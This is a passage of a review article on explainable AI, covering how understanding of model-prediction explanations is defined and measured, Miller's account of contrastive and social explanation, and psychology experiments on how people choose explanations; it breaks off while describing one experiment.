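# What Determines Whether People Understand an Explanation of a Model's Prediction

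## What it means to understand an explanation of a prediction

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Most of this work concerns predictive models, which take in a description of a case and return a guess about it. A bank might enter facts about a loan applicant and get back the probability that the applicant will repay, and a hospital might enter a CT scan and get back the probability that it shows a tumour. Each separate piece of the input is called a feature. The features of a loan application might be income, debts and late payments, while those of an image are its pixels and those of a text are its words.

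In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), Lipton describes the usual way to build a predictive model, in which an algorithm processes a large collection of past inputs, each with its known output, and produces a model that can assign an output to a new input. No programmer writes the rule that leads from the features to the output, and the model contains correlations but no reasons. If the only orange objects in a collection of photographs are basketballs, an image classifier trained on them may label everything orange a basketball. It will score well until it is given a photograph of another orange object, such as a traffic cone.

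An explanation of a prediction is anything given to a person to make that prediction understandable, such as a sentence, a chart, a rule or a similar past case. In feature attribution, one of the most common forms, a method such as LIME or SHAP scores each feature's contribution to the output, and the person sees the scores as a list or, for an image, as a heatmap over the picture. Researchers usually grade these methods on correctness (also called faithfulness or fidelity), which is how closely the explanation matches what drives the model's output. But in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish correctness, a property of the explanation, from understanding, which is a state of the person reading it.

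A person can misunderstand a correct explanation of a prediction. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. "Asthma lowered this patient's predicted risk" would correctly explain one of the model's predictions. A doctor who read it might suspect that the lower risk reflected how past patients were treated, but a patient might conclude that asthma protects the lungs.

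### A definition and its rivals

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review of how people explain things to one another, defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". It takes this definition from *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (Biran and Cotton, 2017). Under this definition, an explanation is one way to help an observer understand the cause of a decision, and using a model simple enough to read directly is another.

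Miller, again following Biran and Cotton, distinguishes explanation, which describes what caused a decision, from justification, which gives reasons to think the decision is good but may not describe how it came about. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that its lending policy has kept defaults low, it has justified the refusal, but the applicant still does not know what caused it.

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) argues that understanding lies on a continuous spectrum, and that a person's place on it depends partly on what they already know. The paper borrows a distinction between functional and structural mental models, where a mental model is a person's idea of how a system behaves. Someone with a functional model of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the bulb. Someone with a structural model knows that the switch closes a circuit and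 that the current heats the filament, and can apply this knowledge to other circuits. Both people understand the switch, and the functional model is enough for someone who only needs to turn on the light.

Researchers don't agree on whether "interpretability" and "explainability" mean the same thing. Miller treats them as synonyms. Broniatowski (2021) distinguishes them in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation in his sense is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic. A person can have either without the other under these definitions.

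Lipton argues that "interpretability" names several distinct ideas, and that authors often call a model interpretable without saying which they mean. Some want grounds for trusting the model. Others want clues about causes in the world, assurance that the model will still work when conditions change, useful information for a human decision-maker, or a check on fairness. Two different kinds of property are supposed to meet these aims. The first is transparency, which in its strictest form requires that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. By that standard, a deep enough decision tree is less transparent than a compact neural network, even though decision trees are usually considered easy to interpret. The second is post hoc explanation, which is added to a finished model and may be informative without revealing how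 the model works. A claim that people "understand" a prediction is therefore vague unless someone specifies what they were supposed to be able to do with it.

### The four factors

*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) repeats the definition but changes "cause of a decision" to "causes of a prediction". It then lists four things that determine how well an explanation works.

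- **The observer.** A domain expert brings more intuition about the subject than an average person does, and the designer of an explanation has to decide how much background knowledge to assume.
- **The goal.** Observers usually want something from an explanation, whether or not they say so. A data scientist might be looking for flaws in the model, a statistician for patterns in the data, and a doctor for reassurance that the model's predictions are sane.
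- **The complexity.** The more complex the model, the more complex its true explanation, to the point where nobody can feasibly compute it. Tsang and colleagues add that an exact account of the model's reasons may not be preferable to one that agrees with people's intuition, and that a middle ground may not always exist.
- **The structure.** This covers both the content of the explanation and its organisation: a list of important features, a plot of how the output moves with an input, a simpler model that imitates the original.

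The complexity that most concerns Tsang and colleagues is feature interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In a film review, "not" and "good" together signal the opposite of "good" alone. The simplest formal case is a model with two features,

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_1x_2.$$

Raising $x_1$ by one unit changes the output by $w_1 + w_3x_2$, so the effect of $x_1$ depends on the value of $x_2$. A list with one score per feature can't show this dependence, so the explanation must either get longer to include it or leave it out.

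The list is informed opinion, with a reference to Miller for the social science but no experiment or ranking. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, had already proposed a longer set of candidates, including the user's expertise, the number of basic units in an explanation and the way those units combine. They called these hypotheses and suggested isolating each one in experiments. Their set also includes the time a person can spare, which is not among the four factors. Time could be treated as part of the goal (a decision at a bedside has to be quick, while a scientist may have days), but it seems at least as important as some of the four.

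The factors that affect understanding are hard to isolate. A data scientist and a doctor differ in both what they want and what they know, so finding that they respond differently to the same chart doesn't show which difference is responsible.

### How researchers measure understanding

Researchers cannot observe understanding directly, so they infer it from what people say or do, mainly in five ways. A person can do well on any of the five for reasons other than understanding.

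The easiest way to measure understanding is to ask people how well they understood. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) separates this subjective understanding from objective understanding, meaning what people have actually grasped, and cites misconceptions and "unknown unknowns" as reasons to expect the two to differ. People also tend to overrate their grasp of complex causal mechanisms, which *Features of Explainability* (2022) raises as a problem for self-ratings. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations had positive effects on subjective understanding but mixed effects on understanding when it was tested. Self-ratings are still worth collecting, since someone who feels lost will probably stop reading, but they are weak evidence that anyone has understood the model.

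Forward simulation is the standard objective test. The person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is true. People can sometimes do this from knowledge of the subject, without understanding the model. If a model identifies birds accurately, for example, a birdwatcher can predict its outputs by naming the birds. Baer and colleagues therefore used artificial time series, so that participants had no prior knowledge of the data. The explanation may also reveal the output. SHAP scores, added to the baseline they start from, equal the model's prediction score, so a person who sees all these numbers can find the output by addition.

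*Rules or Weights?* (2026) formally distinguishes a guess that matches the model's output from one that matches the output the explanation implies. Where the explanation is inaccurate, these two outputs differ, and a reader who understands the explanation perfectly will predict the model's output incorrectly.

In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, an output and an explanation, and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. This is what a rejected loan applicant wants to know. The task tests whether the person knows which features the output depends on near that case, and in which direction, which forward simulation can miss. It is also laborious. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of recommendations made to groups, people took about twice as long on counterfactual questions as on forward simulation, possibly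 because each question required several simulations in a row. A low score may therefore reflect fatigue or overloaded working memory. Experimenters often simplify the task to compensate. For example, *Rules or Weights?* lets people change only one attribute, which leaves out changes that work only in combination.

Error detection tests whether people can tell when the model is wrong. It closely matches the data scientist's goal. Broniatowski reproduces a well-known example in which a classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, and the LIME explanation highlighted the snow in the background. Anyone who understands that explanation knows where the model is likely to fail next. But a person who knows dogs can spot the mistake from the photograph alone, without understanding what caused it. The questions are also usually yes-or-no, so guessing gets half of them right on average, which makes the scores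 hard to compare with those from questions with four or more options.

The remaining measure is the quality of the decisions people make with the model's help. Hospitals and banks often care most about this measure, but it is the furthest from understanding. Suppose a model is right in 90 per cent of cases and a doctor working alone is right in 80 per cent. The doctor can reach 90 per cent by copying every output, without reading any explanations. Copying every output also produces overreliance, which is following the model's advice when it is wrong. So an explanation may change people's decisions by changing how much they trust the model. A person can also understand a model very well and decide no better, because the model added nothing to what they already knew.

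Given all this, it is unsurprising that the measures often disagree. Baer and colleagues treat understanding as a collection of abilities, each of which is evidence of understanding but not the whole of it. Some of their participants predicted the model's outputs accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used, roughly as one would expect of people with a functional mental model but no structural one. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* concludes that a study should use several tasks. Many studies use only one, so a reader has to check which one before accepting that an explanation "improved understanding".

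### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and how closely the task matches real use. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real task or a shortened version of it. For example, doctors make diagnoses using the explanation. The natural baseline is how much an explanation from another human would have helped. These studies are slow and expensive, but they test whether the system serves its purpose.

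Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people doing a simplified task. Lay participants might do forward or counterfactual simulation on an invented problem, or choose the better of two explanations. Lay people cost less than specialists and are easier to find, and the experimenter can vary one factor while holding most others constant.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human subjects. The researcher chooses a formal proxy for quality, such as the number of features in the explanation, and computes it. Many tests of correctness are of this type, such as removing the features that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how much the model's prediction degrades. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this approach appropriate mainly once human experiments have shown that the proxy tracks something people need, or while a method is still immature, but researchers use it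 far more widely. Rong and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 20 per cent of XAI evaluation projects involve human subjects.

The levels of evaluation seem to cover the four factors unequally. A computed score can reflect the complexity of a model and the structure of an explanation, but it leaves out the other two factors, the observer and the observer's goal. Simplified tasks include observers and assign them a goal, which they may not care about. Observers have their own goals only in real use, where the experimenter has the least control. Doshi-Velez and Kim advise matching the claim to the type of evaluation, so a good score on sparsity supports only a claim about sparsity.

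The evidence on the four factors comes from all three levels and from some earlier work. Psychological studies of everyday explanation can show what people ask for and which answers they prefer, though these studies usually concern another person's behaviour or a simple physical event. For complexity and structure, the best evidence comes from controlled experiments that vary the size of a model or the form of an explanation and then test whether people can predict the model's output. Comparisons of experts with lay people provide evidence about the observer. Interviews and surveys are the main source on goals, since participants bring their own, but people might not understand the explanations they say they want. Decision experiments show whether an explanation changes what people do, but need careful design to show why. The newest tests replace the human reader with a language model. This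 makes it practical to run thousands of trials, but the results are useful only to the extent that what confuses people also causes the model to make mistakes.

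## Miller's account of how people explain things to one another

Miller's review, which Tsang and colleagues cite, surveys more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, cognitive psychology and social psychology. It focuses on everyday explanation, in which one person tells another why a particular thing happened. It discusses scientific explanations of general laws only where they help with particular cases.

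Miller wrote the review because he thought AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) had already made this complaint in *Explainable AI*, borrowing the phrase "the inmates running the asylum" from Alan Cooper, a critic of software design. Cooper used it to mean that programmers end up designing software for themselves because they, rather than interaction designers, make the design decisions. By the same reasoning, the people who know a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation of it will help a lay user, presumably because they can fill in whatever it leaves out.

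To support the complaint, Miller and colleagues scanned the 23 articles on the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. They excluded one, a survey of the psychology of explanation, and judged 17 of the rest to be on topic. Eleven of the 17 cited no social-science research on how people explain, and only one derived its method from such research. Fourteen had something to evaluate, and four of those tested it with people. The sample was small and the scoring was coarse. For example, the paper that introduced LIME scored zero for social science, although its authors had run several experiments on how people interpret explanations.

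### Why this rather than that

Miller draws four main findings from the literature. The one he stresses most is that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why something happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil".

Suppose a man asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if he expected her to leave the door closed, but a poor one if he expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain that equally well. People seldom state the foil, the alternative they have in mind, but listeners are good at working it out from tone and context. It is usually what the questioner expected, since people mostly ask for explanations of things that surprise them.

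Foils come in several kinds. A rejected loan applicant might ask why the bank refused her rather than accepting her, why it refused her but accepted her neighbour, or why it refused her this year after accepting her last year. Each question needs a different comparison, so the answer to one may be useless for the others.

Miller's running example is an imaginary program that labels pictures of arthropods for entomologists. It works from a simplified table of features.

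| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

The program labeled one picture "spider" rather than "beetle" because the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. It labeled another picture "fly" rather than "beetle" because the animal has five eyes and beetles have two. Only the number of eyes can explain the second label, since the rows for flies and beetles both list six legs and also match on stingers, compound eyes and wings.

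The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) stated the rule behind these answers, which he called the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. A corresponding event is one that would have helped bring about Q in the way that the cited cause helped bring about P.

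In the spider case, counting eight legs helped to cause the label "spider". The corresponding event for "beetle", counting six legs, did not occur, so the answer meets the condition. In the fly case, counting six legs helped to cause the label "fly", but the corresponding event for "beetle" is also counting six legs. That event did occur, so the number of legs fails the condition. The count of five eyes meets it, because the program did not count two.

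The foil is an alternative outcome, such as the label "beetle", whereas a counterfactual, in the usual sense, is an alternative cause, such as a picture of an animal with two eyes. In counterfactual simulation, one of the tests of understanding described earlier, people often receive the foil and have to supply the counterfactual.

Peter Lipton argued that contrastive questions are generally easier to answer than plain ones. A full explanation of why an animal is a fly would have to cite everything that makes it one, but an explanation of why it is a fly rather than a beetle has to cite only its eyes. The contrastive question is easier only if the foil is specific. If the explainer treats "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?", the answer is again the full list of causes. Miller complains that most AI research on contrastive questions did not look for the difference between the two cases.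 When the fact and the foil are explained separately, the reader has to find that difference.

### Choosing among the causes

Even a specific foil may leave several possible answers. A spider differs from a beetle in four of the table's five features, and any of the four would meet the Difference Condition, yet the program in Miller's example mentions only legs. Miller's second finding is that people select like this all the time. The psychologist Denis Hilton drew the causal chain for a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash, and it contained over 20 events and 30 causes, but people who explain such a crash mention only one or two.

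People tend to pick abnormal causes when they explain an event. Those who ask why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 would rather hear about its faulty seals than about the oxygen in the atmosphere. The explosion needed both, but oxygen is present at every launch, while faulty seals are unusual. People also favour deliberate actions over accidents, and causes that would have produced the outcome even if other conditions had been somewhat different. Psychologists have tested several of these preferences in experiments. Miller calls them biases, and the abnormal or deliberate cause is not necessarily the one that contributed most.

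Feature-attribution methods also select which features to report, but usually by how much each one contributes to the output, so they can select different features from the ones a person would choose. Six legs might contribute heavily to the label "fly" but wouldn't help someone who wonders why the label was not "beetle", because beetles also have six legs. When Miller wrote, he knew of no study that had used the way people select causes to choose which ones an AI system should report.

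### Causes and probabilities

Miller's third finding is titled "Probabilities probably don't matter". He means that people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying as an explanation unless they also learn what causes it. A student who asks why she got 50 per cent in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50 per cent. She will be happier to learn why most students did badly, and happier still to learn why she did. People also do not always prefer the explanation most likely to be true. They would explain the Challenger explosion by the faulty seals, which were a likely cause, rather than by the presence of oxygen, which was certain.

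Whether a statistic explains anything depends on the question. Miller borrows the example of a bag that contains only red balls. If someone takes out a ball and asks why it is red, "because all the balls in the bag are red" is a bad answer, since the ball got its colour from being painted, not from the other balls. But the same answer is good if the question is why a red ball came out of the bag, because the contents of the bag caused that.

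A model's prediction can raise both kinds of question. The pneumonia model described earlier gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. If a doctor asks why the model gave her patient a low score, the answer can be that patients with asthma died less often in the training data. That answer cites a cause, since the pattern in the data shaped the model. If she asks why the patient would be at low risk, the same answer is only a statistic, and she needs to hear that hospitals treated such patients more aggressively. Many explanations of predictions don't make clear which of these questions they answer.

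### Explanation as conversation

The last of the four findings is that explanations are social. Hilton, whose work Miller relies on here, pointed out that "explain" is a three-place verb, as in "someone explains something to someone." He divided explaining into two stages, in which the explainer first works out why the event happened and then presents this to another person to close a gap in that person's knowledge.

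Miller argues that most research on explainable AI covers only the first stage, which he calls causal attribution. Methods at this stage extract the causes of an output and display them. A reader might construct an explanation from those causes, but the method doesn't provide one.

Hilton held that the second stage follows the rules of ordinary conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice had set these out as four groups of maxims:

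- **Quality.** Say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- **Quantity.** Say as much as the other person needs, and no more.
- **Relation.** Be relevant.
- **Manner.** Be clear, brief and orderly.

The maxims require the explainer to have some idea of what the listener already knows. An entomologist who has just said that the animal is an insect learns nothing from hearing that it has six legs. Miller thinks the maxims apply to charts and other visual explanations as well as to words.

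Listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. If someone asks a guest about the food at a party and she replies that it was certainly healthy, the listener gathers that she did not enjoy it. Similarly, someone who reads a list of three important features may assume that the fourth did not matter, even if the designer cut the list at three to save space.

A conversation also lets the listener ask follow-up questions. In Miller's imaginary dialogue, a user who has learned that the animal has eight legs asks how the program counted them, and it highlights the legs on the picture. She asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". She asks why it did not choose "octopus", and it replies that it only classifies arthropods. These answers draw in turn on how the program detects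 features, what data it was trained on and what it is meant to do, none of which a static chart of feature scores shows.

The philosopher Douglas Walton considered how an explainer can know when to stop explaining. He proposed that the explainer test the listener with new questions instead of accepting the listener's claim to understand. Forward and counterfactual simulation are tests of this kind, but in most studies a wrong answer lowers the score and does not lead to a better explanation.

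### The four factors in Miller's account

Miller's account describes the observer more specifically than a label such as "expert" or "lay person" does. The foil comes from what the observer expected, and the observer's knowledge determines which differences between fact and foil are new to them. Their expectations and knowledge both change as they use the system. Miller expects people to need fewer explanations as they learn how a system behaves, and warns that an unrequested explanation beside every decision may distract them.

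Miller illustrates how explanations depend on people's goals with a passage from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson about a death on the road. A physician might give the cause as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defective brake, and a civic planner as the tall shrubs at the corner. All four can be right. The explainer's goals may also differ from the observer's. For example, a bank may want an applicant to trust its decision, while the applicant wants to know what caused it.

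The account partly remedies the problem of complexity. If an explanation has to cite only the differences between fact and foil, its length depends on the number of differences, not the number of causes the model uses. This works less well when features interact. Suppose a lender's model refuses only applicants who have both a low income and a late payment. It refuses Ann, who has both, and accepts Ben, who has neither. Citing either feature alone meets the Difference Condition, but Ann would not learn from it that the model refused her because of the combination. This problem doesn't arise in the arthropod table, where any two types differ in some feature that is enough by itself to distinguish them.

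Miller's account implies that the question should determine the content and form of the explanation. This can conflict with correctness. A neural network may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "number of legs", so Miller suggests that a system might need a second, more abstract model of its own decisions, used only to explain them. He accepts that this model might be an approximation. It could then produce a clear contrastive answer that misstates what the network did.

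### Scoring an explanation by its use to the listener

Miller states his findings informally and does not explain how to trade one off against another. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, give a mathematical version of the conversational view. They imagine a listener who has asked "why?" and does not know which of several causal situations is real. The listener assigns each situation a probability and must choose an action whose reward depends on which one is real. The speaker knows the real situation and wants the listener to choose well.

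The model proceeds in three steps. A literal listener hears "A because B" and rules out every situation in which B did not cause A. The speaker works out what this literal listener would do after each sentence she could say, and picks the sentence that leads to the best result, less any cost in length or difficulty. Finally, a pragmatic listener hears her choice and asks himself in which situations she would have made it. The score of an explanation $m$ in the real situation $w$ is

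$$\text{Goodness}(m,w)=\sum_{a}\pi_L(a\mid m)\,R(a,w)-\sum_{a}\pi_0(a)\,R(a,w).$$

Here $R(a,w)$ is the reward for action $a$, $\pi_L(a\mid m)$ is the probability that the pragmatic listener takes that action after hearing $m$, and $\pi_0(a)$ is the probability that he takes it with no explanation. The score is positive if the explanation helps him, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it leaves him worse off.

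In one of their examples, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday last week and thinks it equally likely that this did or didn't contribute. If only the lateness matters, apologising for the lateness alone is worth 1 to Bob, and apologising for both is worth −1, because it reminds Charlie of the birthday. If both matter, the values are reversed. Bob asks their friend Alice why Charlie is cross. She has time to name only one cause and says, "Because you were late."

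Bob learns nothing from Alice's answer if he takes it literally, since he already knew that his lateness was a cause. But if the birthday had mattered, Alice would have mentioned it, because that would have been more useful to him. So Bob infers that only the lateness matters, apologises for that alone, and gets a reward of 1. Without her answer he would have had to guess, with an expected reward of 0. Her explanation therefore scores 1 − 0 = 1 if both of them reason perfectly, but 0 if Bob takes it literally.

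Often the speaker does not know what the listener has to decide. For these cases, Harding and colleagues substitute a game in which the listener picks one cause to change and scores according to how often changing it would change the outcome. Suppose a thatched house burns down in a drought, in a place where one house in ten has a thatched roof and six summers in ten bring drought. If a fire needs both thatch and drought, changing the roof makes a difference in the 60 per cent of cases with a drought, while changing the weather makes a difference only for the 10 per cent of houses with thatch. The speaker should cite the thatch, the rarer cause. If either is enough to start a fire, changing the roof matters only when there is no drought (40 per cent), and changing the weather matters whenever the roof is not thatched (90 per cent). The speaker should then cite the drought, the more common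 cause.

This matches a pattern psychologists have found in how people choose which cause to cite. It also lets a listener who knows how common each cause is infer from the speaker's choice whether the causes work together or separately. A program that always reports the highest-scoring feature does not follow this convention, so a person who reads its output like a human explanation might draw a false conclusion about how the features combine, even if the reported feature did affect the prediction.

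Harding and colleagues argue that several recognised virtues of explanations follow from the score without further assumptions, including relevance to the listener's interests and a preference for causes he did not know about. However, the score is hard to apply because it requires a description of what the listener believes and what he might do, which a designer will rarely have. In their examples, Harding and colleagues also assume that the speaker knows all the causes and has no interests of her own, but a company explaining its own model may not know all the causes and may have interests of its own.

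### From people to machines

Nearly all the research behind these accounts studied people explaining things to other people. Miller argues that it also applies to AI systems, because people treat artificial things as if they had minds. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. People will therefore probably expect an AI system to explain itself as a person would. But an explanation can meet their expectations and still leave them with a false mental model of the system.

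Finding the foil is also harder for a machine, which may have no tone of voice or shared history to infer it from. Miller suggests asking the user, or assuming that she wants a comparison with the normal case. A system that diagnoses glaucoma might compare a patient with typical people who do not have the disease. If the user wanted a different comparison, the explanation will be correct but will not answer her question.

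Some questions may have no foil. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, accepts that contrastive explanations are useful but denies that all explanations are contrastive. He argues that an open question such as "Why did this person get this prediction?" can be answered if the model is simple enough, such as a linear model with few variables. Miller reports that some philosophers think people ask such plain questions out of curiosity, and contrastive ones when something surprises them. This matters for at least one goal on Tsang and colleagues' list. A data scientist looking for flaws in a model may have no foil in mind because she does not yet know what is wrong.

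A more serious worry is that an explanation designed around human preferences may please people without informing them. According to the research Miller reviews, people like explanations that are simple, cover many observations and agree with what they already believe, and they often choose a simple explanation over a more probable complicated one. A system that followed these preferences when explaining the pneumonia model to a doctor would leave out asthma, because she believes asthma is dangerous. She would find the explanation sensible but miss the one clue that something was wrong with the model.

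Miller writes that if the aim is to generate trust, simplicity and agreement with prior beliefs should be weighed alongside likelihood, or even above it. He adds that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if it leads people to act well. Such an explanation would not make a decision interpretable by his own definition, which is based on understanding the decision's cause. An experiment he cites also counts against leaving a lot out of an explanation. Kulesza and colleagues found that people formed the most accurate mental models of a music recommender from explanations that were both accurate and complete, although these took more effort to use.

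One safeguard is a stricter standard of correctness, such as the one Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* for research on the computations inside neural networks. They require an explanation to yield the same outputs as the network and its intermediate steps to closely match the activations at each layer. This standard doesn't refer to a listener, so nobody's preferences can lower it. But human limits still affect what counts as an explanation, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi define one as a compressed description that helps someone understand. A zip file, for example, is a compressed description, but it doesn't help most people understand its contents. They also concede that their field depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn.

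In 2023 Miller proposed a different kind of system, which he called evaluative AI. He argued that AI tools for decision-makers should present evidence for and against the hypotheses a person is considering, instead of a recommendation with reasons attached. If an entomologist cannot decide between a fly and a beetle, such a tool might show her that the five eyes count in favour of a fly and against a beetle, and that the six legs fit both. She would then choose the label herself. The tool would not have to guess her foil, because she would have named the alternatives, and it could not make a recommendation seem more attractive, because it would not give one. It could still mislead her by showing the wrong evidence, and she would have to do more work than if it gave her an answer.

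## Experiments on how people choose and judge explanations

Miller supports much of his account with psychology experiments. In a typical experiment, people read a short description of an event and then choose an explanation, rate one or write their own. The experiments described here did not involve machine-learning models, but they are relevant to the four factors because the experimenter could change one thing, such as the reader's task, while keeping the facts of the case the same.

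### One cause or several

*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) describes an experiment in which Read and Marcus-Newhall (1993) told participants that a woman named Cheryl had felt tired, gained weight and had an upset stomach. One explanation was that she was pregnant. The other was that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. Participants rated the pregnancy explanation higher, whether they were asked how good or how probable each explanation was. This result fits Paul Thagard's theory, which predicts that people prefer explanations with fewer propositions.

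Lombrozo points out that people may have preferred the pregnancy explanation only because it was more probable. If mononucleosis, giving up exercise and a virus each have a one in ten chance and are independent, the chance of all three is one in a thousand. Pregnancy could be ten times rarer than any one of them and still be ten times more probable than the combination. Read and Marcus-Newhall had also asked people how probable each separate cause was, and by those answers the complex explanation was less probable than the simple one in every story.

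To separate simplicity from probability, Lombrozo invented diseases and told 144 university students how common they were. The students read about Treda, an alien with sore minttels and purple spots who lives on a planet of 750 aliens. One disease causes both symptoms, another only the sore minttels, and a third only the spots. The students chose the "most satisfying" explanation. Each saw one of eight sets of disease frequencies, with 18 students per set.

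In one set, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, 250 had the one that causes sore minttels, and 220 had the one that causes spots. If the last two diseases are independent, the number of aliens with both should be about

$$750\times\frac{250}{750}\times\frac{220}{750}\approx 73.$$

The pair of diseases was therefore about one and a half times as probable as the single disease. Yet 61 per cent of the students who saw these numbers chose the single disease. When the pair was ten times more probable, over a third still chose the single disease.

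Fewer students chose the single disease as the pair became more probable, so they did take the frequencies into account. Lombrozo fitted a curve to their choices and found that, as a group, they behaved as if they had initially believed the single disease to be about four times as probable as the pair, and had then used the frequencies roughly correctly. In the case above, this turns odds of 50 to 73 into 200 to 73, which predicts that 73 per cent of students would choose the single disease. The actual figure was 61 per cent, but each percentage is rough because there were only 18 students per set. The analysis also treats the share of students who chose an explanation as the probability the group gave it. A person who always picked the more probable explanation would have chosen the pair here every time.

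Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the result. Most of the students (69 per cent) correctly solved a separate joint-probability problem, and those who did were not significantly more likely to choose the pair. Stating the joint probability mattered much more. In a later experiment with 48 students, Lombrozo told one group that about 73 aliens had both diseases, and only 17 per cent of that group chose the single disease. She gave the other group the original information but asked for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one, and 46 per cent chose the single disease. People seem to use simplicity in place of a probability they haven't been given.

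Simplicity is often a reasonable substitute for probability. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) note that people may assume diseases are rare, which would generally make having one more likely than having two. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2018), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, also attribute the preference for simple explanations to their generally higher prior probability.

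The preference also depends on how the causes combine. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a study of 544 adults, who preferred one cause to two most strongly when they had two independent effects to explain, as in Treda's case. The preference was modest when the two causes together were enough to produce a single effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement. Of the three, the second is closest to feature interaction, as when the lender's model refused Ann for her low income and late payment together. So people may resist a two-feature explanation of such a refusal less than Treda's case suggests, especially if it includes how often the combination occurs.

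### Which event people undo

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, studied which conditions people change when they imagine that an event had not happened. They suggest that people sometimes judge whether A caused B by imagining that A had not happened and checking whether B still occurs. If so, people should be likely to cite conditions as causes when they can easily imagine them being absent.

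Kahneman and Tversky had students read about Mr Jones, a banker who is driving home from work. The light turns amber at a major intersection, and he brakes hard although he could easily have gone through. When the light changes and he starts to cross, a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car and kills him. In one version, given to 62 students, Jones left work at his regular time but took an unusual route along the shore to enjoy the view. In the other, given to 61, he took his regular route but left early to do some chores. The students were asked to continue the family's thought, "If only...". The table counts what they changed first, leaving out a few answers of other kinds.

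| What the student changed | Unusual route | Unusual time |
|---|---|---|
| The route | 33 | 8 |
| The time he left work | 2 | 16 |
| His stop at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| The teenager's presence | 13 | 18 |

Students mostly left the route alone when it was normal and changed it when it was unusual, and they treated the time the same way. Kahneman and Tversky call a change that removes something surprising "downhill" and one that introduces something unlikely "uphill". Uphill changes were rare. No student wrote that Jones would have lived if he had reached the intersection two or three seconds earlier, although the meeting of the two vehicles was an extraordinary coincidence. This suggests that people do not simply remove the least probable condition. They also seem not to replace one arbitrary value with another that is equally likely.

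Fairly few students removed the teenager, whom most people would consider the cause of the crash. Kahneman and Tversky thought this was because they had told the students to empathise with Jones's family. They wrote another version in which the boy, Tom, quarrels with his father, grabs the car keys from the table and drives off. When students completed "If only..." on behalf of Tom's relatives, 68 per cent removed him from the scene, most often by imagining that the keys weren't on the table. Only 28 per cent of those who answered for Jones's relatives mentioned him.

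Kahneman and Tversky describe the study as preliminary. Completing "If only..." is also different from answering "Why?", because a grieving family may dwell on what they could have done differently without considering it the cause. The results bear most directly on counterfactual explanations, which tell someone what change would have led to a different prediction. Suppose a program looks for the smallest change that would have got a loan approved, and finds that the applicant's bank account needed to be eleven days older. This may be correct, but it resembles the few seconds that no student in the study thought of changing. The applicant would probably find it more natural to imagine undoing a single missed payment in an otherwise clean record.

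### How the task changes the rating

Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, tested whether people judge the same explanation differently when they need it for different tasks. Earlier studies tended to change something else along with the task, such as the question or what the participants knew. Vasilyeva and colleagues kept both the same.

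In the first experiment, 412 people recruited online read about invented organisms and objects. One was the glenta, a microorganism whose light-seeking photoreceptors make it rise to the ocean's surface during the day, where it replenishes its oxygen. Participants then rated an explanation of why a particular specimen rises, from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). A formal explanation cited the specimen's category ("because it's a glenta, and glentas rise"), a mechanistic one cited the photoreceptors, and a teleological one cited the need for oxygen.

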